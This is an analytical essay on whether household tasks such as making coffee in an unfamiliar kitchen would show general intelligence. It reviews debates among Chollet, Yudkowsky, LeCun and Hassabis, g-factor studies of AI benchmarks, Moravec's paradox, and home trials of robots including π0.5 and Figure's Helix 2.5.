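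If "housework" means everything a good live-in carer does, it may take general intelligence. Very few systems short of AGI would pass that test, so by the probability calculation for the coffee test, a pass would be strong evidence of AGI. Tidying a room in a strange house is much weaker evidence. Care work also tests abilities that are useful outside the home, such as weighing the duty to keep a secret against a medical risk, whereas skill at finding mugs is of little use in a hospital or an office. Even twenty years of excellent care would not show directly that the robot could learn chemistry. We would have to infer that, as we do with human carers, but we know much more about what human carers have in common with chemists than about what a robot would have in common with them.

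The second job Brooks describes is for a program that plans a dialysis ward, including the layout, the machines, the staff and the experience of the patients. He asks the reader to assume that no such ward has ever existed, so that the job stands in for any task that is new to humanity. The planner needs no body, so Brooks, who had earlier argued for robots as the basis of AI, was now willing to count a program in the cloud as an AGI. He does say that it must be "well grounded in what it is to be human", which leaves open how a program without a body would get that grounding.

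### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's 2017 essay argued that no AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. Besides citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he argued mainly that a mind works only as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in a reply that MIRI published.

**A human brain in an octopus.** Chollet asks whether a newly made human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He thinks the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to control a body at all. Mind Matters (2018), a website sceptical of claims about AI, agrees and compares the belief that intelligence can move between bodies to old stories about minds in fish and trees.

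Yudkowsky replies that the brain's movement system might be like a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, whatever the evidence, or like Laplace's rule of succession after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 0.73 but keeps updating. If the coin is then replaced with one that lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule falls to 143/1,100, or 0.13, after 1,000 more flips with 70 heads, and to 773/10,100, or 0.08, after 10,000 more flips with 700 heads. Yudkowsky says a thousand flips would be enough, which is a bit optimistic, but the example shows that built-in expectations can slow a learner down without stopping it. He adds that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes, and that it would matter little if an AI needed three days to master an octopus body.

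This reply refutes the claim that a mind can only control the body it started with. But the people at the console grew up with human bodies, so the example shows that a developed mind can learn to control a strange body and leaves open whether a mind could develop in one. How much experience the switch takes is an empirical question, as Yudkowsky agrees, but he doesn't see why it matters. It matters little for the intelligence explosion but a lot for household robots. If a robot has to relearn every chore when its maker changes the gripper, its skill is tied to a particular body as well as to a particular kind of place.

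**Children without human culture.** Chollet also argues that feral children, who grew up in the wild, "become effectively animals" and can't pick up language or human behaviour afterwards. He admits that the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because neglect can harm a child in other ways.

Yudkowsky accepts that children need company, but argues that this doesn't show every possible mind does. He compares this need with the visual part of the brain, which develops badly in a child who never sees light. Light and other people were both reliably present as humans evolved, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop without them. Engineers build cars with wheels, though evolution never produced an animal with them. He also points to Go, where the program AlphaGo started from a large record of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without any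 and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself.

The reply is logically sound, since a fact about how one species develops does not limit what machines can do. But the Go example is weaker evidence about housework, because AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game and could play millions of perfectly realistic games inside a computer. Nobody has exact rules for how a kitchen works, let alone a family. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the broader problems that people solve, and he may be right, but only trials can settle whether self-teaching will work as well on those problems.

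**Very clever people.** Chollet argues that if brains were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would be solving impossible problems and taking over the world. Since they mostly live ordinary lives, he concludes that circumstances must be the bottleneck. Yudkowsky quotes Scott Aaronson's counterexamples ("von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"), but his own reply is better. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so we can infer little from the differences among people about a mind 100 times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, it would be a mistake to conclude that no human could walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket.

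The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them, and cited the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he also thought that a large and fast enough simulated population of average people would speed up science. That seems right, so Chollet's conclusion about machines doesn't follow from his evidence about individuals, even if that evidence is sound.

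Chollet's last argument, probably his best, is that most of what we call human intelligence is stored in civilisation, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions. A smart human who grows up in the jungle without these "is but a hairless ape". He argues that no individual could build an AI alone, though billions of people over thousands of years may manage it together. Chollet thinks the resulting AI will be no more able than one person is to build something greater by itself.

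Yudkowsky answers that civilisation's achievements don't set an upper limit for a single machine. Humans had studied Go for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. He also cites the match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The Go example refutes the general rule that a single machine can't exceed what civilisation achieves. The Kasparov match doesn't help his argument much, because Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents. It shows that one person who has absorbed a culture can beat a crowd, but Chollet's claim was about a person without that culture.

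Chollet's point that much of human knowledge is stored in civilisation still holds. Yudkowsky replies that a machine can take in that stored knowledge, and asks of a superhuman AI, "It can't eat the Internet?" Language models have since learned from a large part of the world's written text. This fits both views, because their ability depends on civilisation, but they gained it without growing up in a human body or family. But books leave out a good deal of what people know about housework. For example, few people have written down how hard to pull on a sticky drawer.

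### LeCun, Hassabis and the space of possible tasks

The dispute resumed in December 2025 between two people with more influence over AI research. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the term means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He had said much the same in a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and gave it as the reason his group at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence".

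Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He supported this by citing the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

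LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They denied confusing the two terms and said that people have neither kind of intelligence. They argued that even if a brain is a Turing machine in principle, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

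Arithmetic supports their argument. A panel with 30 switches has 2^30 possible settings, or about a billion. If a rule fixes whether a lamp is on for each setting, there are 2^(2^30) possible rules. A person can learn a simple one, such as that the lamp is on whenever the third switch is up. But the shortest statement of nearly every rule is about as long as a list of a billion separate answers, which no person could memorise.

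Hassabis's argument from Turing machines doesn't avoid this problem, and it has another weakness. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. It could run the right program for a task if somebody supplied one, but intelligence mostly consists of finding that program.

However, the lamp rules that people can't learn have no pattern in them. No machine could learn them either, except by seeing nearly all the answers, and nobody has any use for them. The no-free-lunch theorem applies here again, with the same limit. Every finite learner shares this failure, so it is no reason to call people narrow. Hassabis seems to use "general" roughly as most people do, to mean able to handle a very wide range of problems that have some structure. LeCun seems to mean something like "all problems", and by that standard nothing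 is general and the word has no use. Goldfeder and colleagues would agree that the word has no use, since they want to drop it.

Both men also had views on how to build better AI, which don't follow from their views on generality. A month after the exchange, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, they agreed that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" AGI, although later in 2026 he thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. In April, LeCun told an audience that AI needs "world models", which predict the state of the world after an action and so make planning possible, and that systems should learn them from images, video, audio and other noisy data (Brown University, 2026).

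### What Magnus Carlsen's chess shows

The main example on LeCun's side is chess. LeCun says people are bad at it because they don't have the memory to search through many possible continuations. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. It is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They argue that if even the best human adaptation to chess falls this short, people can't adapt to everything and seem general only to themselves.

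The premise is true. In the 1990s, Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and a person spending a minute on each would need about 380 years to examine that many. But the premise concerns skill at one task, while the conclusion concerns breadth. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still the more versatile athlete. To show that people are narrow, one would have to identify many useful tasks they can't learn at all, and chess isn't an example, since Carlsen learned it.

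If losing to a specialist disproved generality, no system could count as general. The paper argues that when resources are limited, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat a system that divides its resources among many. So one program could beat any AGI at chess and another could beat it at folding laundry, but the AGI could still do both jobs and many others.

The example does refute the stronger claim that a person can become excellent at anything with enough practice. Chess can be played far better than Carlsen plays it, and limits on memory and speed keep people well below that level. The paper's other example, echolocation, supports the same modest point. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, which is an impressive adaptation, but bats are much better at it. The route-finding puzzles that Chollet used in 2019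 are more convincing evidence that the human mind is better suited to some problems than others, because people do well at them until the task goes against how they ordinarily navigate.

Hassabis replied instead that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. The paper points out that those programs are easy to write, but they are easy for people to write, so it is odd to count this against human generality. Chollet would reply that the credit belongs to civilisation and its tools. Much of this disagreement is about whether "human intelligence" means what one person can do with only a chessboard or what one person can do with a computer and a library.

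### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring it by how fast a system learns new skills. They mention the coffee test with some approval, as a reminder that language alone is not enough and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places.

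Their slogan is that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. One reason is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. They grant that training on one task improves performance on another when the tasks have enough in common, and that one large system might do both jobs well if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This concession turns the slogan into advice about design. A system made of specialists could still be as broad as anyone likes if it could handle a task that none of its parts was built for, which Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI" could not do.

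SAI has two problems as a standard for household robots. First, Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", but they don't define that word, so somebody still has to choose which tasks count. Second, how fast a system learns depends on what it already knew. A robot that has trained in thousands of kitchens may need no time to adapt to the next one, and would get a perfect score for speed, but all that training would lower its score under Chollet's formula. A fair test of adaptability would have to measure how long the robot took to become competent at a chore unlike anything in its training.

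### Three theses

These arguments run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Intelligence needs some environment.
- Intelligence needs a body.
- No intelligence is general.

| | Needs an environment | Needs a body | None is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Not his subject |
| Brooks, 2018 | Yes | Not for the ward planner | Treats AGI as a goal |
| Chollet, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
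| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| LeCun, 2025–26 | Yes | Asks for sensory data | Yes |

Hardly anyone denies the first claim. Legg and Hutter built environments into their formula, and Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical voice in the field who thought problem-solving could go on independently of its surroundings. But the claim doesn't require a physical environment such as a kitchen. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Brooks that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them cost less and need less specialised expertise. An agent working in an operating system gets feedback from something its designers didn't make up for the purpose, which was much of what Brooks had wanted from robots.

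The second claim is the one that would make a household robot important. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, lists whether cognitive skills are "disembodied" as a separate issue from whether they need concepts. The claim that a mind needs a body has two versions. One is that a mind needs a working body at every moment, which is hard to believe, since people who become almost completely paralysed can go on thinking as well as before. The other is that a mind needs a body to develop. This is still an open question, partly because there are so few clear test cases. A language model has no body, but it learned from text by people who had bodies, so it is debatable whether it developed without one.

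LeCun's argument from childhood is about data, though it can be mistaken for support for the second claim. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much visual data as the largest language models have taken in text. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. The comparison is rough because most of the visual data is repeated from one moment to the next. Even if it holds, a system could get the data from video without moving a limb, and LeCun notes that blind children learn through touch instead. The argument also doesn't apply directly to vision-language models, which learn from images as well as text.

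Even if AGI requires a body, a capable body may not be enough. A robot that succeeded at making coffee would then have met one requirement of AGI, and a robot's failure would be evidence that it lacked something essential. If AGI does not require a body, the failure may reflect only the limits of robots.

The third claim, that no intelligence is general, gets a lot of attention but affects the household test least. Chollet, who supports it, conceded in an interview on the AI Podcast's *What is Intelligence?* that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality", though each is specialised in one category of problems. LeCun, another supporter, expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun mainly rejects the name.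 A person can therefore accept the third claim and still expect AGI, in the sense of human breadth, within a few years or within a century. Accepting the claim doesn't change how relevant a robot making coffee is to that forecast.

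## Whether skill at one task predicts skill at others

The household test looks convincing because of what we know about people. Someone who can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen can almost certainly also hold a conversation, count change, learn a card game and find the way home. We have seen these abilities together in nearly everyone we have met. People also have similar brains and acquire their skills in similar ways, by growing up among other people, so one skill is a good sign of the rest.

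People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about why. Whether a robot's skill at making coffee predicts skill at other tasks depends on the answer, because the robot has neither a human brain nor a human upbringing.

### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, such as vocabulary and number puzzles. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts this among the most replicated findings in psychology. Spearman explained the pattern by a single underlying ability, g, for "general". The g factor is the corresponding statistic, a number for each person that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common.

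One common way to calculate it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the largest share of the variation between people. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If five tests are unrelated, the largest factor explains 20% of the variation in scores, as much as a single test. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people. Krakauer adds that g factors from different sets of tests correlate with each other at above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts success in education and at work.

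So the statistic is solid, but it doesn't establish that people have a single general capacity. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) warn that one factor in the scores does not imply one "general intelligence module in the brain". They compare three explanations. The first is a common cause. A row of cheap thermometers rises and falls together because the temperature does, and g might likewise be a real property, such as mental speed, that affects every test. The second, which goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that the mind contains a great many small processes and any two tests draw on some of the same ones. The third is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow: language helps a child to think, and thinking helps the child to learn language. Van der Maas and colleagues write the growth of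 each ability as

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Lᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Lᵢ, summed over every other ability j

where xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, Lᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. In their simulations the limits are independent of each other, so no simulated person has a general advantage, yet the finished abilities still correlate. If all the Mᵢⱼ are equal, the equation implies exactly the same correlations as a common cause that affects every test equally. The correlations alone therefore can't tell us which explanation is right.

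If sampling or mutualism is correct, g summarizes a complicated system without driving it, as a stock-market index does. Neither explanation is established. Some very narrow tests track g closely, which is hard to explain by sampling, and one critic of mutualism objected that g is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other. But van der Maas and colleagues point out that a century of research has produced no consensus on where a common cause would come from, and they think all three explanations may play a part.

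The coffee test depends less on this dispute than it might seem, because g describes differences between people. Nearly every healthy adult can make coffee, and a test that everybody passes can't correlate with anything. When a stranger makes coffee, we infer that they can also hold a conversation. That inference relies on what people have in common, and a study of how people differ can't show that a robot has it too.

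### The g factor in AI models

AI models do differ greatly from one another, so researchers can apply the same analysis to them. Krakauer treats each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or problems, as a mental test. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but include only 42% of the possible scores. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 pairs correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

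The main analysis uses five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, far more than g does in people. But much of this arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, just as ten-year-olds beat six-year-olds at both spelling and long jump. Krakauer corrects for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lies above or below it, which lowers the share to 77%.

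| Models analysed | Number of models | Benchmarks | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92% to 77% and perhaps on to 64%. Krakauer attributes it to laboratories first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and then beginning to specialise. That may be right, but the evidence for the fall is weak. Seven models are very few, and the first period lasted 13 months against about six for the second, so general improvement over time probably raised the first figure more. The 64% comes from four models, too few for any test of significance. The evidence for the general factor itself is stronger. When Krakauer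 shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, the real first component was reliably larger than the shuffled ones in every set of models big enough to test, while a second component never was.

Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that the remainders correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between strength in one area and strength in another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and one can be high only if others are low. With exactly equal weights and equally variable remainders, the average correlation would be −0.25 whatever the models were like. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively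 with science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. On 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for size. A conventional analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation, while an analysis that included size found two large factors that explained 41% and 36%. However, the second analysis also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without including size split the dominant factor in almost the same way. Size clearly explains part of the correlation, but the number of general factors seems to depend on how the tests are scored.

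Even a robust general factor would not explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all.

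Epoch AI's own data offer weak evidence for the contingent world. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and a second, borderline one distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which at the time were unusually good at long computer tasks but not at vision or advanced mathematics. That pattern matches what Anthropic had chosen to work on. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if one ability carried over to everything.

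In the deep world, a household robot could hardly become good at working in unfamiliar kitchens without becoming good at other things, whereas in the contingent world, a company could pay to improve its kitchen skills alone. These analyses can't show which is true of robots, because they tested only language models, on benchmarks that didn't involve handling objects.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a memory game that is the closest thing to housework in this literature. The player looks for tokens in closed boxes, opening one at a time, and loses points for going back to a box that cannot hold one, which is much like looking for coffee in a stranger's cupboards. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves. The AI models always had the record, yet when they had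 to read the boxes from a picture, several scored close to zero on the hard version. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description, which added no new information. The models had trouble using information they had already been given, whereas people had trouble remembering where they had looked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the paper also confirmed a general factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models, so models can show a general factor and still have weaknesses very unlike those of people.

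### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject. They reject what they call the linear model, in which machines progress along a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

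Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. They object to a single scale because there is no neutral way to list all the goals and environments or decide how much each should count, which resembles the problem of choosing a reference machine. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They add that seeing, grasping with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but there is little reason to think these abilities are parts of one thing.

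They argue that AGI enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from success at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, and that sceptics can't infer a lack of general intelligence from one bizarre failure. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no human would do, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this disproves human intelligence. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Both points apply to the coffee test. It is a single kind of task, so passing it wouldn't show broad ability, and failing it wouldn't rule out general intelligence, even though people find it easy.

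Intelligence could still be "massively multidimensional", as Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, even if one number accounts for half or more of the variation among AI models. The correlations between benchmarks hold among systems that resemble each other, mostly language models with overlapping training data. A scale can rank such systems well and still mislead when we use it to compare one of them with a person or a household robot. Similarly, the g factor ranks people, but nobody would use it to compare a person with an octopus.

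Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker where it moves from "no single scale" to giving up the distinction between narrow and general AI. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. They also grant that a chess machine is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. So AGI, in the sense of roughly human breadth, could be a usable idea even if most comparisons between minds have no definite answer.

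One could also measure breadth directly, without assuming an underlying intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks. It shows that the models with the best scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, are not always the ones that people prefer to use or that do best at practical jobs. On this definition, a robot that makes coffee has shown generality only over kitchens until somebody tries it on other tasks.

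### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Chess is the clearest example of a task that people took as a sign of general intelligence and that a machine then mastered without having it. Allen Newell, I. J. Good and others expected a great deal of a strong chess program. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would do more than play chess. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one might decline a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Writing after Deep Blue's success, Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found the passage far-fetched even in 1979.

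The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a specialised chess computer. Distillations, a history of science magazine, compares its method to guessing a neighbour's four-digit bank code. A person would start with a birth year or a house number, while a brute-force program tries 0000, then 0001, and so on. Deep Blue was more selective, but it still relied on enormous speed where a human player relies on experience. This was possible because chess has exact rules, which let a computer work out the result of any move without making it.

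Newell and colleagues partly foresaw this in their 1958 paper linking chess to the core of human intellect. In a passage that MIRI reprints, they cautioned that there might be a trick for playing excellent chess that was as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg and taught us nothing about the mind, though they saw no sign of one.

People judged that only a general intelligence could play chess well because they could think of no other way to do it. Deep Blue did it by searching through possible moves. That method won't work in a kitchen, which has no exact rules to search through, but training on huge numbers of demonstrations may turn out to be a way to do housework without general intelligence.

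Moravec's paradox can seem to imply that a robot that can do housework can also reason, because it suggests that housework is the harder of the two for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He gave much the same evolutionary explanation as Brooks. He added that we don't notice how hard seeing and moving are because we do them without effort, while abstract thought seems hard only because we are still bad at it.

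Moravec's point was that the order of difficulty differs between people and machines. In either order, a machine may be able to do a hard task but not an easier one. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion, but a person had to move its pieces. Similarly, a robot could find its way around any kitchen and be unable to play checkers, if nobody had given it that ability.

The paradox may not be a reliable rule. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Suppose we sort tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and find 100 in each of the four groups. We then couldn't predict how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for people. But researchers seldom discuss tasks that are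 easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If we leave out those 200 tasks, the remaining 200 fit the paradox perfectly, because each is easy for one and hard for the other.

Narayanan's other evidence is computer vision, once a standard example of what machines couldn't do. Its performance improved sharply around 2012 because of methods whose main ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan warns that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics at any time.

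This is a good argument against using the paradox to forecast, but it doesn't refute the more modest observation that we are poor judges of how hard our own effortless skills are. Fortune (2025) reported a version of this observation from its AI conference that December, where speakers said humanoid robots could do backflips while many struggled to climb stairs or fetch a glass of water. All of these tasks are physical, so the contrast isn't between thought and movement. A robot can rehearse a backflip on a flat floor, but a glass it has to fetch may be anywhere.

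### How much a pass or a failure should count

The odds formula for the coffee test is easier to follow as a count of cases, here with invented numbers. "General" means general in the abstract sense. Suppose we give each of 1,000 systems a 10% chance of being general, so that 100 are general and 900 are not. Suppose also that 80% of the general systems would pass the test, but only 1% of the others would.

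Then 80 general systems and 9 others pass, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 90%. This is roughly how the situation looked to the people who proposed the test in 2009.

Now suppose that companies learn to train robots specially for housework, and 40% of the systems that are not general can pass. The same 80 general systems pass, but so do 360 others. A pass now raises the probability that a system is general only to 80 out of 440, or about 18%. The coffee is as good as before, but a pass is weaker evidence of generality because more systems can pass without being general, as happened with chess.

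Testing the systems in more houses would not help much, because a robot trained for kitchens that has managed one unfamiliar kitchen will probably manage the next. If the general systems and the others pass the second house equally often, the probability that a successful system is general stays at 18%. It would help far more to give the 440 successful systems a task unrelated to housework that they were not trained for. If 80% of the general systems and 1% of the others passed, about 64 general systems and 4 others would be left, and the probability would rise to about 95%.

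The same calculation works for failures. With the original pass rates, 20 general systems and 891 others fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 2%. That is strong evidence against generality, stronger than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about single failures might suggest, but it depends on general systems being much more likely to pass. If robot hands were so clumsy that 95% of systems failed whether they were general or not, 95 general systems and 855 others would fail, and the probability would stay at 10%. A language model with no robot to control always fails the coffee test, however intelligent it is, so its failure is not evidence about whether it is general.

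## Robots trained for household work, in home trials and in commercial use

Success in a household test is strong evidence of general intelligence only if robots without general intelligence rarely succeed. People could only guess how often such robots succeed until September 2026, when Figure published how often its robots completed three chores in homes they had never entered. To interpret such figures, we need to know what was new to the robot and what its training had already covered.

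### Four levels of transfer

A robot that folds the towels it practised on, in the room where it practised, shows no transfer. Anything beyond that falls on one of four levels:

1. New objects: the robot handles a towel or a mug that was not in its training.
2. New homes: it works in a building with an unfamiliar layout, furniture and lighting.
3. New tasks: it does a chore it did not train for, such as laying a table when it has only learned to fold laundry.
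4. New domains: it does something other than housework, such as algebra or drafting a contract.

A trial in a new home usually involves new objects as well, but a robot that copes with new homes may be unable to do a new task. Chollet's "broad" generalization covers roughly the first three levels, and abstract general intelligence requires new domains too. Companies can use "zero-shot" for any of the four, so it helps to check each time what the robot had no training on.

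### How π0.5 learned housework

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, announced its model π0.5 in April 2025. That makes it an old model by the standards of the field, but Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) is still a clear guide to how a vision-language-action model learns. The training goes roughly like this:

1. The builders start with a vision-language model. From images and text on the web, it has already learned what a pillow looks like and where people put dirty plates.
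2. People steer robots through chores by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movement of every joint. The inventor of a set of robot challenges told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that an operator does a task hundreds of times.
3. The model receives a recorded image and instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make the error smaller, and repeats this a great many times.

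Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings, from about 100 homes, of the kind of wheeled robot it later used in the tests. It added recordings from fixed robot arms in many other homes, from other types of robot, and of people coaching a robot through a chore aloud. It also kept some ordinary training on web data, such as captioning pictures.

When a person tells the robot to clean a bedroom, π0.5 first produces a smaller instruction in words, such as "pick up the pillow". It then turns that instruction into one second of joint movements, divided into 50 steps.

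Physical Intelligence tested the model in homes that were not in the training data, where the robot put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors. It did not always succeed on the first try. It did better as the training data covered more homes, and with about 100 homes it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. This comparison is more informative than the success rate alone, because a robot that does about as well in an unfamiliar home as in a familiar one fails mostly from lack of skill, not because the home is new to it.

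Physical Intelligence also retrained the model with parts of the data left out:

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without the data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without the fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

These percentages are averages over parts of a task, such as the share of objects that reached the right place, so a robot could score 80% without ever completing a whole task.

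The web data made almost no difference to the cleaning tasks but helped a lot with unfamiliar objects, presumably because a robot can't fetch something it doesn't recognise. Knowledge from outside the home transferred to housework, but the coffee test depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from housework to tasks outside the home.

The table also has some bearing on whether learning transfers between robot bodies. *RDT2*, a project that trained a model on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations from a hand-held device, describes most robot systems as working well only on the hardware they were trained on. But π0.5 performed much worse when it was trained without the recordings from other robots, so at least some of what a robot learns about housework must carry over from one body to another.

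### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an earlier model that completed a long chore without help, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. That model learned from data collected in the place where it would work, but the next one, Helix 2.5, was meant to work without such data. Figure published the results from the 30 rented homes in Adcock's announcement on 17 September 2026.

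The Korean article *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It bought the toys, towels and bedding separately, used an AI model to check that none of them appeared in the training data for the three chores, and then had people check again. The robot used whatever sofa, bed and folding surface the home had. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the bed.

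Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. Figure also set time limits of one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

| Chore | Needed for success | Without human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
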